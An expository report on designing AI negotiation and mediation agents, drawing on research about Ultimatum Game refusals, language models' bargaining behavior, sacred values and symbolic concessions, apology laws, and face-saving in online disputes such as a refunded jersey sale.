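The model is more useful for explaining why very different people make similar refusals. Using data on 96 participants in an earlier experiment, the authors estimated that 29% would share nearly 40% of a sum they could divide as they liked, and would also refuse some low offers. Another 38% would share nothing but would also refuse low offers. The remaining 33% would accept anything. An agent that saw only the refusals could not tell whether the person refusing was generous or selfish.

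The paper treats these predictions as qualitative, with good reason. Its average predicted threshold is about 3% of the money, compared with 33% in an experiment by Brañas-Garza and colleagues. The predictions therefore don't give a maker a reliable default threshold.

### Language models as responders

Corazzini and colleagues had Gemma-7B, a small Google model, respond to offers from pots of 2 to 10 units, repeating each setup 100 times. It accepted practically any positive offer. The paper estimates the model's α at 0.454, which is hard to reconcile with that behavior. By the formula above, a responder with this α would refuse 2 out of 10, and one that accepts 1 out of 10 has an α of at most 0.125. Combining pots of different sizes may have pushed the estimate up, since one unit is a larger share of a smaller pot.

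Not all models behave like Gemma. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) summarizes several studies in which language models rejected low offers unless the prompt told them to maximize their money, though the results varied with the model and the wording.

In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) ran 2,700 bargaining games over $10, telling each player to be greedy, fair or selfless. A refusal led to a new offer, for up to five rounds. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

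The models almost always chose a strategy that matched their instructions, but those told to be greedy or selfless reached less extreme splits than the researchers expected of people with those attitudes. Even two greedy players reached a deal in 93.7% of games. The paper suggests that training on human preferences may have softened the models' behavior. If a user wants a firm minimum, having ordinary code check each offer against a number seems safer than telling the model to be greedy.

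Emotion can also move a model's threshold for rejecting an offer. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered models every whole-dollar share below half of pots from $5 to $15. They induced sadness or disgust either by telling the model to act as a person with that feeling or by altering its internal activations. Human responders reject more unfair offers when they are sad or disgusted. Of the six models tested (Qwen3-4B and 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and two versions of Olmo3-7B), all but Olmo3-7B Instruct shifted the same way. Its shifts were weaker or went the opposite way.

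Tak and colleagues suspect that the effect is so consistent partly because the models' training data often describes the game and its findings. They also found that models which reason before answering tend to maximize expected money when given no goal. An agent built on such a model might accept nearly any offer by default, then become pickier after reading an unhappy message.

That would be a bad trait in a negotiator. The jersey buyer's sad story about a dying nephew could conceivably make the agent refuse a refund it would have accepted for a buyer who gave no reason. This is speculative, since the experiment explicitly told models what to feel, and newer models may behave differently. But makers can easily test for it by running the same offers with and without the story.

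### How people judge a machine that refuses

Even if a user wants the agent to refuse an unfair offer, other people might think software shouldn't do so. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, expected to find this attitude. They ran two studies with a total of 2,658 people, using samples designed to represent the British and American populations.

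Both studies used Krupka and Weber's method for measuring social norms. Participants rate how socially appropriate an action is on a four-point scale, which the researchers convert to scores from −1 to 1. Participants earn a bonus if their answer to a randomly chosen question matches the most common answer in their group, so they have a reason to report what they think most people believe, even if they disagree.

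The British study, with 1,153 people, used the Dictator Game, in which one player, the dictator, divides £10 and the other must accept the division. Half the participants rated divisions made by a person, and half rated divisions made by a language model to which that person had delegated the decision. Both groups rated an equal split most appropriate. But for eight of the 11 possible splits, including every one that favored the dictator, participants judged the model's choice less appropriate than the same choice by a person. The biggest gap, about 0.21 points, was for giving the recipient £4.

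In the American study, 1,505 people rated how appropriate it was to reject each possible offer in the Ultimatum Game. One group considered two human players, another considered a human responding to a language model's offer, and a third considered a language model responding to a human's offer. Participants rated a rejection by a model about as appropriate as one by a human. The difference was not statistically significant overall, nor was it significant for any single offer after the researchers corrected for making 11 comparisons.

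This is encouraging for anyone building an agent that refuses, but it doesn't prove that people see no difference. For offers of 0, 1 and 2 out of 10, the model's rejection was rated roughly 0.1 lower on average, and a secondary regression analysis found significant differences at 0 and 2. People may judge an agent slightly more harshly for the refusals it would make most often. The participants were also outside observers judging strangers in a single round, and a seller whose offer an agent has just turned down may be less understanding.

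People found it more acceptable to reject a generous offer (6 or more out of 10) when the model made it, but this wasn't true of low offers. Niszczota and Antoniou interpret the finding about generous offers as disapproval of a machine giving away too much of its user's money. So people may expect an agent to protect its user's share.

Even if users approve of an AI refusing an unfair offer, the other side may not make a decent offer in the first place. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf et al., 2025) describes experiments with 3,552 people in which ChatGPT sometimes made decisions on behalf of a participant, who received the resulting money. When proposers knew that ChatGPT would respond, their average offer fell from 4.81 to 4.53. When ChatGPT made the offer, responders raised the minimum they would accept, but only from 4.12 to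 4.17.

Earnings fell when ChatGPT was involved, and they didn't recover when people were told that it followed the other participant's own preferences. Those preferences came from seven either-or questions, such as whether to favor fairness or efficiency, so a better-informed agent might do better. When people didn't know whether they faced a person or ChatGPT, they behaved much as they did toward people. This gives makers a commercial reason to hide that their agents are AI, though doing so would be dishonest to the other side.

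*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) reports a larger penalty. In the experiment, 2,234 people bargained in groups of three over 12 points, and any two could agree on a division and leave out the third. Humans made every decision, but the screen labeled some players as AI. In mixed groups, those players earned about 18% less per round. Human proposers facing one opponent of each kind offered 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI." The gap was nearly as large when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person, although the experiment couldn't rule out that this description made a modest difference.

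Godazgar and colleagues can't say whether people offered less because they expected an AI to accept less or because they thought it deserved less. The reason matters for a negotiating agent's strategy. If proposers assume that software will accept any offer, an agent that announces a minimum and sticks to it should get better offers. If they think software has no claim to fair treatment, the same policy may lead to more impasses, which will hurt the user.

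### Who sets the threshold

Accepting any gain is the easiest rule to build. It suits a user who wants the money and doesn't expect to deal with the other side again. But a seller who learns that a popular agent accepts any gain has little reason to offer more than a few dollars, and the agent's users would then do worse than people who bargain for themselves.

If the user sets a threshold, the agent doesn't have to guess about their pride. A threshold also gives the agent a bargaining advantage if the other side knows about it, because the agent won't get tired or embarrassed and give in. But like the points, the number can become outdated during the dispute. A buyer who insists on at least $30 may feel differently when the seller offers $25 and the alternative is nothing. Asking why the user wants that minimum, with questions like the two above, would help the agent recognize when the reason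 no longer applies.

The agent could instead infer the threshold from the user's past choices. Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, a user who accepts 3 out of 10 but refuses 2 has an α between about 0.33 and 0.75. People can learn one another's preferences in roughly this way. In *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught* (Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues, 2025), participants accepted or rejected offers for someone else and were told after each decision what that person would have preferred. A model in which participants gradually worked out the person's α and β fitted their choices better than models in which they learned only the right answer for each offer.

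Real users will rarely supply that much feedback, and their choices can mislead. Someone who accepted a poor refund last month may have been too busy to argue. Zhang and colleagues also found that learning someone's preferences changed the learner's own. After acting for a person who rejected even offers in that person's favor, participants became more likely to reject offers that favored them. A user who watches an agent refuse deals might similarly adopt its standards. If the agent kept learning from the user, it would then be copying a preference it had helped create.

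The choice of threshold matters less if the agent can consult the user before acting on it. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compares an AI delegate, which accepts or rejects offers without a user veto, with an advisor, which recommends a move and explains why. A negotiator could act as a delegate while making counteroffers and become an advisor when an offer falls below the user's minimum. Outside the Ultimatum Game, there is usually time to ask. The agent could show the buyer the $5 offer, explain what they would lose by walking away, and let them decide whether to refuse.

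If the offer is about to expire and the user can't be reached, the agent should follow any minimum the user has set. If there is no minimum, the agent should probably default to accepting a small, one-off refund, unless accepting would give up the claim to the rest.

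## Symbolic concessions and apologies

Every threshold in the last section was a sum of money, so a high enough offer would always meet it. But there are some things people won't sell at any price. *Reframing Sacred Values* (Atran and Axelrod, 2008) reports that the psychologist Douglas Medin has offered people an exact copy of their wedding ring, plus a large cash bonus, in exchange for the original. They generally refuse, and those who accept are usually getting divorced or come from cultures where a ring doesn't symbolize the marriage.

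For most of its owners, the ring is a *sacred value*, something people refuse to trade for material gain and take offense at being asked to sell. The anthropologist Atran and the political scientist Axelrod count non-religious concerns such as fairness and collective identity as possible sacred values, along with holy sites. They also cite the Lakota Sioux, who have angrily turned down hundreds of millions of dollars for the Black Hills because they regard their claim to the land as a claim to their identity as a people.

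### Why a bigger weight doesn't help

In the points formula, extra money always improves a settlement at least slightly. An agent's maker might try to represent a sacred value by giving it so much weight that no realistic sum could make up for losing it. Under a stricter rule, which economists call lexicographic preferences, the agent compares two deals on the sacred issue first and uses money only to break a tie. Eswaran and Neary (2018), in *On the Resolution of Conflicts Over Sacred Goods*, reject this rule as a general description because it implies that people would hold on to the value even if it destroyed them.

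Both versions also get the effect of money wrong. In either one, adding $1,000 to a deal someone hates improves it a little or makes no difference. But if the offer of money is itself an insult, adding it makes the deal worse.

A simple repair is to let the money term change sign. Suppose that a deal asks someone to give up a sacred claim. Their score could be

U = −L + a·g − b·m

where L is the loss of the claim and m is the money offered for it. The term g is 1 if the other side gives up something sacred of its own and 0 if it doesn't, and a and b are positive numbers. Someone who wants the same thing but doesn't hold it sacred would have a plus sign in front of b. The formula is only an illustration, but it makes two predictions that an experiment can check. Money should make the deal worse for people who hold the claim sacred, and a sacrifice by the other side should make it better.

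### The peace-deal experiments

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested similar predictions by surveying 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, about half of whom identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The settler survey took place in August 2005, a few days before Israel withdrew from Gaza, and the Palestinian surveys followed within a year.

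All the participants opposed the compromises, and some rejected any trade, however much it would benefit their people. The researchers call this second group moral absolutists. They made up 46% of the settlers (on giving up land), 54% of the students (on both Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return) and about 80% of the refugees (on the right of return).

Each participant read one of three randomly assigned versions of a peace deal. The basic version asked their side for a painful compromise. The second added a material incentive, and the third instead added a symbolic concession by the other side. Each group had two such deals.

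| Participants | Basic deal | Material incentive | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Palestinians recognize the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognizes the Palestinians' right to a state and apologizes for all wrongs done to them |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
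| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their sacred right of return |
| Settlers | Israel recognizes the right of return as legitimate but takes in no refugees | Israelis live in peace and prosperity | Palestinians recognize the Jewish people's right to the land of Israel |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right of return | The US and EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
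| Refugees | Palestinians recognize the Jewish people's right to Israel, and refugees settle only in Palestine | Palestinians live in peace and prosperity | Israel symbolically recognizes the right of return as legitimate |

The researchers wrote the symbolic concessions to have no practical effect. In every version of the first settler deal, for example, Israel takes in no refugees, so the Palestinians' renunciation of the right of return does not change how many refugees Israel admits.

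Among participants who opposed a compromise without holding the issue sacred, the incentive reduced anger and support for violence, as the points formula predicts. It made the absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. Distaste for cash doesn't fully explain their reaction, since in two of the six deals the incentive was a life free of war or violence.

Symbolic concessions reduced the absolutists' anger in all three groups. Among students, the odds of intense anger and disgust fell by about half compared with the basic deal. Among refugees, the odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack also fell by about half, and among settlers, intense support for violence fell by three-quarters on a similar measure. The concessions didn't make participants more confident that the deal would be carried out peacefully, so greater optimism can't explain the change.

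These effects are striking but easy to overinterpret. Absolutists who read about a symbolic concession were less angry than those who read the basic deal, but that doesn't mean they would have accepted the deal they read. The evidence on violence is less complete than the evidence on anger. Ginges and colleagues report that symbolic concessions lowered support for violence among settlers and refugees, but they don't report a result for students. The basic comparison for settlers had a p-value of about .06 on a one-tailed test, which is a lenient standard. Each of the three odds figures is based on a different outcome, so the researchers had some freedom to pick the most impressive ones.

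The deals were also hypothetical, so participants could tell an interviewer that no sum would ever be enough without having to live with the answer. Some researchers call such commitments "pseudosacred" because American students in laboratory experiments gave them up fairly easily. But people who were merely holding out for a better offer should have softened when the offer improved, and the absolutists hardened. The violence measure has a separate limit. Settlers and refugees predicted how far their own group would support violent opposition, which is weak evidence of what any participant would do.

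Eswaran and Neary cite similar results from Sachdeva and Medin's 2009 study of disputes between Hindus and Muslims in India over the Babri mosque and Kashmiri independence. The pattern therefore isn't unique to one conflict, although Medin worked on both studies, so the replication isn't fully independent.

Political leaders may respond differently from the public. Atran, Axelrod and Davis (2007) put similar trades to leaders in Syria, the Palestinian territories and Israel. *Sacred barriers to conflict resolution* quotes some of the 14 people they interviewed. Musa Abu Marzouk, the deputy chairman of Hamas, refused a deal without a right of return, and refused more emphatically when it came with American aid: "No, we do not sell ourselves for any amount." He said an apology was important but only a beginning, because Palestinians had lost houses and land. Benjamin Netanyahu, then Israel's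 opposition leader, was open to a two-state deal if the Palestinians recognized the Jewish people's right to a state, but he also wanted new Palestinian textbooks and a border that kept Israel's main airport out of range of shoulder-fired missiles. For these leaders, a symbolic concession could open negotiations but didn't replace the material terms.

### What negotiators can do

Negotiators often leave sacred issues until last or try to settle them with a large enough payment. Atran and Axelrod think both approaches backfire, because the unresolved issue blocks agreement on ordinary issues and the payment is an insult.

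Atran and Axelrod offer German reparations as an example of a better sequence. In 1951 Israel was desperately short of money, but it refused to consider any payment from West Germany until the Germans publicly declared contrition for the murder of Jews. After serious negotiation over the text, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer acknowledged the Jews' immeasurable suffering in a speech to parliament. He also said that most Germans had abhorred the crimes and taken no part in them. Atran and Axelrod call this contrition half-hearted, but it was enough for reconciliation to begin, and Germany later paid reparations.

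In 1995 Japan set up a fund for women it had forced into sexual slavery during the Second World War, but stressed that the money came from citizens, not the government. The governments of Taiwan and South Korea rejected the payments and accused Japan of failing to take moral responsibility. A payment can thus cause offense when it replaces an acknowledgment of responsibility, even if it would be acceptable alongside one.

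The size of a payment can matter as well. Atran and Axelrod asked families and supporters of Palestinian suicide bombers how much compensation a bomber's family should receive. Respondents found 10,000 dinars more acceptable than 100,000, and a million much less acceptable still. A modest sum could help a family that had lost a wage earner or a home, but a large one would make it look as if the bomber had died for money. A negotiating agent that doubled its offer after a refusal would be making the same mistake.

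Atran and Axelrod also advise looking for gestures that matter little to the side making them and a lot to the other. In 1971 the American table tennis team lost match after match in China, where the sport was a matter of national prestige. Americans hardly cared about losing, and the visit helped to improve relations. Cricket between India and Pakistan wouldn't work this way because both countries care about winning. In the jersey dispute, deleting the word "FRAUD" may be such a gesture, a small loss to the seller that the buyer values highly.

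Sometimes the two sides can keep a sacred principle but change what it requires. The United States demanded unconditional surrender from Japan in 1945 but let the emperor keep his title and liberty. David Ben-Gurion accepted a partition that left Israel without Jerusalem, postponing one sacred aim to achieve another. Atran and Axelrod chose these cases to illustrate their advice, so they aren't evidence of how often it fails. Gestures can also endanger the leaders who make them. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, broke a taboo by visiting Israel and signing a peace treaty, and Egyptian extremists assassinated him in 1981.

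### When both sides have to move

Eswaran and Neary use a model to examine when two groups would be willing to give up something of value for such gestures. Groups A and B both regard the same land as sacred. If they fight, they spend efforts X_A and X_B, and each ends up with part of the land. If they negotiate, an arbitrator divides the land and they save that effort. An arbitrator who gives both sides equal weight awards each the share it would have won by fighting, so they gain only the saved effort by negotiating.

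Talks can't start until each group has softened its own members' commitment to some core value, for example through a public campaign. Call these efforts K_A and K_B. The chance that the groups will settle by negotiation is

P = 1 − e^(−λ·min(K_A, K_B))

where λ measures how effective the campaigns are. Because only the smaller of the two efforts counts, a group that does more than the other wastes the difference.

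Let γ be the weight the arbitrator gives to A, between 0 and 1. Measured in units of each group's own effort, the gains from negotiating are

G_A = 2γX_A and G_B = 2(1 − γ)X_B

A group's first unit of campaigning raises the chance of a settlement by about λ, so it is worthwhile only if λG is greater than 1, where G is the group's gain from a settlement. The group with less to gain therefore sets the limit. If both groups meet this condition, the highest chance of a negotiated settlement is 1 − 1/(λG), where G is the smaller of their gains.

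Suppose each side would spend 10 units on fighting and λ is 0.2. With a neutral arbitrator (γ = 0.5), each gains 10, λG is 2, and the chance of a settlement is 50%. If the arbitrator leans toward A (γ = 0.8), B's gain falls to 4 and λG to 0.8. B then has no reason to campaign, and the chance of a settlement drops to zero.

In this model, even a lopsided settlement over an ordinary good would beat fighting, but when the good is sacred, a mediator that either side considers biased can prevent the gestures that would have made talks possible. This is a serious problem for an AI mediator if one party supplied or paid for it. Yet neutrality isn't always best in the model. When fighting would hurt one group much more than the other, that group may make a gesture only if the arbitrator favors it, which conflicts with a mediator's duty to favor neither side.

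The model assumes that gestures work and uses that assumption to predict who would make them, so it isn't further evidence for the survey findings. It also gives no way to measure λ in advance. Eswaran and Neary attribute the failure of the Oslo peace process to a λ that was too low, but the same explanation would fit any failed talks.

### What an apology does to a settlement offer

Most disputes are less grave than the one over Jerusalem, and most people who want an apology also want compensation. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether apologizing helps to settle a claim or only gives the other side an admission of fault. Robbennolt (2003), in *Apologies and Legal Settlement*, tested this with 145 university employees, who were asked to imagine that a cyclist from their neighborhood had run into them, leaving them with a broken arm that needed surgery, and had offered to cover their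 out-of-pocket costs.

The injury and the offer were always the same, but the cyclist's words varied. Some participants read no apology. Others read a sympathy-only version, in which the cyclist was sorry that they were hurt and hoped they would feel better soon. In a full apology, the cyclist also admitted going too fast and not looking, and took all the blame.

| What the cyclist said | Would accept the offer | Unsure | Would reject it |
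|---|---|---|---|
| No apology | 52% | 5% | 43% |
| Sympathy only | 35% | 40% | 25% |
| Full apology | 73% | 13–14% | 13–14% |

Sympathy alone mainly left people unsure what to do. A full apology made them less angry, and they judged the cyclist more moral and more likely to be careful in future. They even thought the same amount of money better made up for their injuries.

The increase from 52% to 73% is not a reliable estimate. Robbennolt spread the 145 people over seven versions of the story, about 20 in each, so four or five people account for the difference. The effect of a full apology on accepting rather than rejecting the offer narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .057). In a follow-up study with 361 people, she varied how bad the injury was and how clearly the cyclist was to blame. Full apologies again improved opinions of the cyclist, but apologies had no significant effect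 on whether people would settle.

In the follow-up, sympathy tended to hurt the cyclist's standing when the injury was severe or the fault was clear, but there were signs that it helped when the injury was minor or the fault was uncertain. The jersey dispute is minor, and the buyer and seller disagree about who was at fault. A seller who honestly denies lying might therefore do some good by expressing regret that the nephew didn't get his present, but the same words could sound evasive if the buyer had a screenshot of the original listing.

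Robbennolt later studied what people would ask for, as well as which offers they would accept. In *Apologies and Settlement Levers* (Robbennolt, 2006), 556 people playing the injured person stated their bottom line, the amount they hoped for and the amount they thought fair. Apologies shifted these figures in ways that made settlement more likely. According to her review, *Apologies and Settlement* (Robbennolt, 2009), people who received an apology hoped for less and thought a lower sum was fair in some circumstances.

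*Apologies, Remorse, and Amends* (Robbennolt, 2024) reports that lawyers react the other way, tending to raise all three figures when their client receives an apology. Robbennolt told the University of Illinois news bureau that lawyers' training may make them more alert to an apology's legal value, and that their fees may also play a part: "As some lawyers say, you can't take one-third of an apology." An AI negotiator that has learned from legal advice could pick up the same habit and treat an apology as evidence for a higher demand, even when the apology was most of what its user wanted.

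### Apologies that can't be used in court

Fear that an apology will be used as evidence discourages people from apologizing. Massachusetts responded in 1986 with a law that kept expressions of sympathy after an accident out of court. By 2019, 39 states and the District of Columbia had apology laws intended to reduce malpractice claims, according to McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*. California's law protects sympathy but not an accompanying statement of fault, while Colorado's protects both when they come from a health care provider.

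Lee Taft objects on moral grounds to legal protection for apologies. In *Apology Subverted* (Taft, 2000), he emphasizes the moral side of apologies and how they help heal injuries that money can't measure. Admitting a wrong and accepting the consequences is difficult, and Taft argues that if the law removes the consequences, it also removes some of the apology's moral content. In *Apology Within a Dialectic* (2005), a reply to Robbennolt, he accepts that full apologies may promote settlement but denies that this alone justifies protecting them. He also worries that injured people will take a tactical apology at face value and give up valuable legal rights.

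Taft's opponents can reply that keeping apologies out of court helps people who sincerely want to apologize but whose lawyers won't let them. Robbennolt (2003) offers some support for this view. She told some participants that a cyclist's apology could be used in court and others that it couldn't. Participants recognized that the cyclist was less likely to be trying to avoid a lawsuit if the apology could be used in court, but they rated both apologies as equally sincere and were about equally willing to settle. Taft could answer that protected apologies are dangerous because people find them just as sincere.

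Apology laws seem not to have worked as their supporters hoped. McMichael and colleagues used records from a national insurer that covered 90% of American physicians in one specialty from 2004 to 2014. The laws had no significant effect on claims against physicians who performed surgery. For those who didn't, the laws raised the probability of a lawsuit and the average payment. A later study by McMichael found that malpractice premiums rose too, most of all for internists, who see the same patients for years.

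One explanation is that apologies tell patients about mistakes they would otherwise have missed. A patient can usually trace an injury to an operation, but an error in years of office visits is harder to spot. Varela (2021) offers another explanation in *Why do apology laws fail*. Plaintiffs can't tell whether a wrongdoer wants to repair a relationship he values or only to avoid a trial, but when an apology can be used in court, mostly the sincere will risk making one. Legal protection lowers that risk for everyone, so plaintiffs trust apologies less.

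For example, suppose that 40 of every 100 wrongdoers are truly sorry. When apologizing is risky, 36 of those 40 apologize, and so do 6 of the other 60, so about 86% of apologies are sincere. If a law removes the risk and all 100 apologize, only 40% of apologies are sincere. A plaintiff who settles only when an apology is more likely sincere than not would settle before the law but go to trial after it.

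In Varela's model, before the law took effect, the judge couldn't tell a guilty defendant who stayed silent from an innocent one, so the guilty one paid less. Once the law keeps rejected apologies out of court, the judge can't identify guilty defendants who apologized either. The average award therefore rises, which gives insincere defendants another reason to apologize and avoid trial.

The malpractice data don't distinguish between these explanations, because doctors who see patients for years have both more valuable relationships and mistakes that are harder to notice. Robbennolt's experiment is some evidence against the signaling account, since her participants didn't discount protected apologies. But each participant judged only one apology, and people might grow more suspicious after receiving many protected ones.

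Under Varela's model, legal protection for apologies should work better in short relationships and where the wrongdoer's reputation is at stake, because there the legal risk deters even sincere apologies. If an online sale to a stranger ends in hostile reviews, for example, a mediation service could reasonably promise the seller that an apology made in the chat won't become evidence. A clinic that sees the same patients for decades might do better without such a promise.

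### When software writes the apology

Language models also make apologizing easier, by reducing the effort of writing. A thoughtful letter used to be some evidence that its sender had spent time thinking about what they did. Now that anyone can get one in seconds, good wording is much weaker evidence of that. The reasoning is the same as for apology laws, because the effort may once have deterred some of the people who didn't mean it.

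But admitting fault publicly, returning $75 or taking down a review is just as much of a sacrifice when software writes the apology, so an apology that comes with such acts can still be convincing. To make an apology believable to the buyer, a seller's agent should therefore focus less on eloquence and more on what the seller is prepared to do.

It isn't obvious that recipients will adjust. If they start to distrust every polished apology, sincere people will find it harder to make amends. If they don't, as the experiment on protected apologies suggests, a company could use easily produced apologies to settle claims cheaply. In *Apologies as Tort Reform*, Arbel (2016) describes his and Yotam Kaplan's similar argument that using the law to encourage apologies from insurers, hospitals and large firms may undermine liability and so weaken the deterrent against doing harm. A company whose software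 apologized persuasively to every customer could have the same effect without any change in the law.

Another of Robbennolt's experiments tested whether an apology loses value when someone else prompts or delivers it. In *The Effects of Negotiated and Delegated Apologies in Settlement Negotiation* (2012), people viewed a full apology much the same way whether the wrongdoer offered it spontaneously, the injured person asked for it, or a mediator suggested it. A full apology from the wrongdoer's lawyer improved their view somewhat, but less than one from the wrongdoer did.

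This is encouraging for AI mediators, which could suggest an apology without spoiling it. An AI negotiator that apologizes on its user's behalf resembles the lawyer, and people may well discount its apology as much or more, because a lawyer can at least report having seen the client's remorse. An apology that the user sends personally, with help on the wording, falls somewhere in between. How people judge it will probably depend on whether they know about the help and how much of the content came from the user. Hiding the help is risky because a recipient who finds out later may decide that the regret was fake too.

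Software can still help a lot with an apology. Robbennolt (2024) describes a good one as naming the wrong and the harm, accepting responsibility and expressing regret, often with a promise to change and an offer to put things right. An agent can guide its user through these parts and point out phrases that undo them, such as "I'm sorry, but" and "I am sorry, if." It can warn that the refund offer, or a review still calling the buyer a fraud, contradicts the apology. It can also explain the legal risk. Varela notes that insurers have regularly told clients that apologizing would void their coverage, so an agent that apologizes automatically after a car accident could cost its user far more than the repair.

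The user has to supply the facts and the regret. Before drafting anything, the seller's agent should ask whether the seller changed the listing, what they are sorry for and what they would do differently. If the seller says the listing was accurate, the agent can't honestly write that the seller misled anyone. It can express regret about the misunderstanding, if the seller feels any, or tell the buyer that the seller doesn't accept the accusation. The seller should read the final text and decide whether to send it. If the seller can't be reached, the agent can still discuss the refund but should leave the apology until the seller answers.

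Philosophers set a much higher standard for the most complete kind of apology. In *Apologies in Criminal Sentencing*, Smith (2017) describes a "categorical apology" as a demanding ethical act that indicates a kind of moral transformation, close to religious repentance. A drafted apology can't supply that transformation. But Smith doesn't think lesser apologies are meaningless, and few buyers of a $75 jersey would insist on repentance. An agent could ask its user how much is enough, since some buyers will be satisfied with "we sent the wrong shirt" and others will want the owner to write to them personally.

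Customer service software also raises the question of who is apologizing. A chatbot that writes "I'm sorry that you are having a problem" hasn't wronged anybody, and it isn't admitting fault on the company's behalf. Robbennolt's results suggest that when the company is clearly at fault, such sympathy may be worse than saying nothing. To do better, the company has to authorize its software to admit specific mistakes, such as a wrong shipment confirmed by its records, and have it pass other cases to an employee who can take responsibility.

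A mediator can help when each side is waiting for the other to apologize first. In one of the dialogues described earlier, the buyer wouldn't apologize until the seller admitted a mistake, and the seller gave up. An AI mediator could ask each of them privately what they would be willing to say if the other did the same, and reveal the two statements only if both agree to the exchange, so neither would risk a humiliating refusal. Atran and Axelrod similarly recommend trying out an apology in private or through back channels first. The mediator could suggest wording, but each party should approve their own statement. The mediator also shouldn't tell either party that the other feels remorse unless the other has said so.

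The mediator can use the same private conversation to find out whether a demand is sacred, by asking each party whether any sum would make up for going without the apology and making clear that nobody is offering money. If a party says no, the mediator should stop proposing to exchange the apology for money and look for something the other side could acknowledge in return. The refund can remain in the negotiation as a separate item, with its own justification, so that nobody feels they were paid to drop the subject.

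## Saving face and defending honor across cultures

A seller who can easily spare $75 may still refuse to pay it because paying now would look like surrender. In *Interaction Ritual*, Goffman (1967) explained this reluctance through what people claim about themselves when they deal with others. In any encounter, in person or at a distance, people take what he called a line, a pattern of words and actions that expresses their view of the situation and of everyone in it, especially themselves. Face is the positive value a person claims through that line. The jersey seller has taken the line of an honest shopkeeper with a clear returns policy.

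Goffman describes face as a loan from society, which can withdraw it from anyone who doesn't live up to it. Once someone takes a position, other people base their responses on it, which makes changing it awkward. This is why a seller who has kept typing "all sales are final" finds it hard to give a refund.

An accusation threatens face by contradicting the image a person presents, as when a shopkeeper who claims to be honest is called a liar. A demand can threaten face without accusing anyone. Friedman, Olekalns and Oh, in *Cross-Cultural Difference in Reactions to Facework During Service Failures*, distinguish attacks on a person's autonomy from attacks on their place in a community. "Refund me today" treats the seller as someone who takes orders, while "you're a fraud" lowers the seller in other people's eyes. Forcing the seller to back down does both, because the seller obeys and also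 seems to admit guilt.

Goffman thought people usually repair such damage in four steps. Someone challenges the misconduct, the offender offers to put it right, the offended person accepts, and the offender shows gratitude. The offer may be an explanation, a show of self-reproach or compensation. Compensation shows that the offender takes the other person's feelings seriously enough to give something up, so the offended person can accept the explanation without looking weak. Even a buyer who doesn't need $75 may therefore want some payment.

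If the offender ignores the challenge, the challenger also risks losing face, because letting the matter drop would show that the challenge was a bluff. Goffman describes two ways out, violent retaliation and leaving in a visible huff, and says that both save face but do serious harm. The KODIS chat that ended in insults and a walkout fits this pattern well. Goffman also points out that people tolerate humiliation more easily from someone they'll never deal with again. That should help the buyer and seller in the jersey dispute, who are strangers, but their reviews show everyone else who backed down.

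### Ways to back down

A party can back down more easily when there is an explanation of how the trouble came about. A seller who says "The warehouse packed the wrong shirt" can pay and still be seen as a careful trader correcting a mistake. The injured side can also supply the explanation. Goffman notes that offended people sometimes tactfully offer excuses on the offender's behalf. A buyer's agent could write that two listings might have got mixed up, but it should do so only if that is a real possibility, because inventing an excuse would be lying.

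A mediator can also spare both sides from having to make the first move. Goffman quotes a historian's description of quarrels in China in which each side would lose face by approaching the other, so a neighbor reconciled them. A seller who would never offer a refund may agree to one that the mediator proposes, and can truthfully tell other people that it was the mediator's idea.

SquareTrade, which mediated disputes between eBay users, built something similar into its website. For $15, a user with a complaint could bring in a human mediator, and the two sides then stopped communicating directly through the site. The mediator proposed a resolution, which took effect only if both sides clicked to accept it. eBay removed negative feedback only when SquareTrade confirmed that both users had agreed. Neither side had to concede first or back down in front of the other. The exchange of apologies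 described in the last section, in which the mediator reveals both statements or neither, works the same way.

Confidential settlements don't suit everyone. If a seller has publicly called a buyer a fraud, the buyer may want an equally public correction, because a confidential settlement would leave the damage to the buyer's reputation in place. The parties can still negotiate in private and agree on a statement to publish.

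The wording of the settlement can give each side something to be proud of. Suppose it reads, "The buyer returns the jersey unworn, and the seller refunds the full price as an exception to the store's policy." The buyer can tell people that they got their money back, and the seller can tell people that the policy stands. The text leaves open who was at fault because the parties have chosen not to settle that question. It should still specify the amount, the deadline and who pays the postage, or they will soon have a new dispute.

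### Explanations, commands and anger on eBay

Real disputes offer some evidence that wording matters. In *Sticks and Stones*, Brett and colleagues (2007) used Goffman's theory to predict the outcomes of 386 disputes between eBay buyers and sellers from the text the disputants wrote. Their regression analysis found that disputes were more likely to settle when disputants gave a causal account, and less likely when they expressed negative emotion or issued commands. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for negative feedback and whether the buyer or the seller had filed the complaint.

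The study can't show that rewording a complaint would have saved the deal. People in an honest mix-up have more to explain and less to be angry about, so they might settle however they word their complaints. Still, a negotiating agent loses nothing by changing "Send my money back now" to "I ordered a Bryant jersey and got another player's, so I'd like a refund." The demand is the same, but the seller now has a reason to agree other than being told to.

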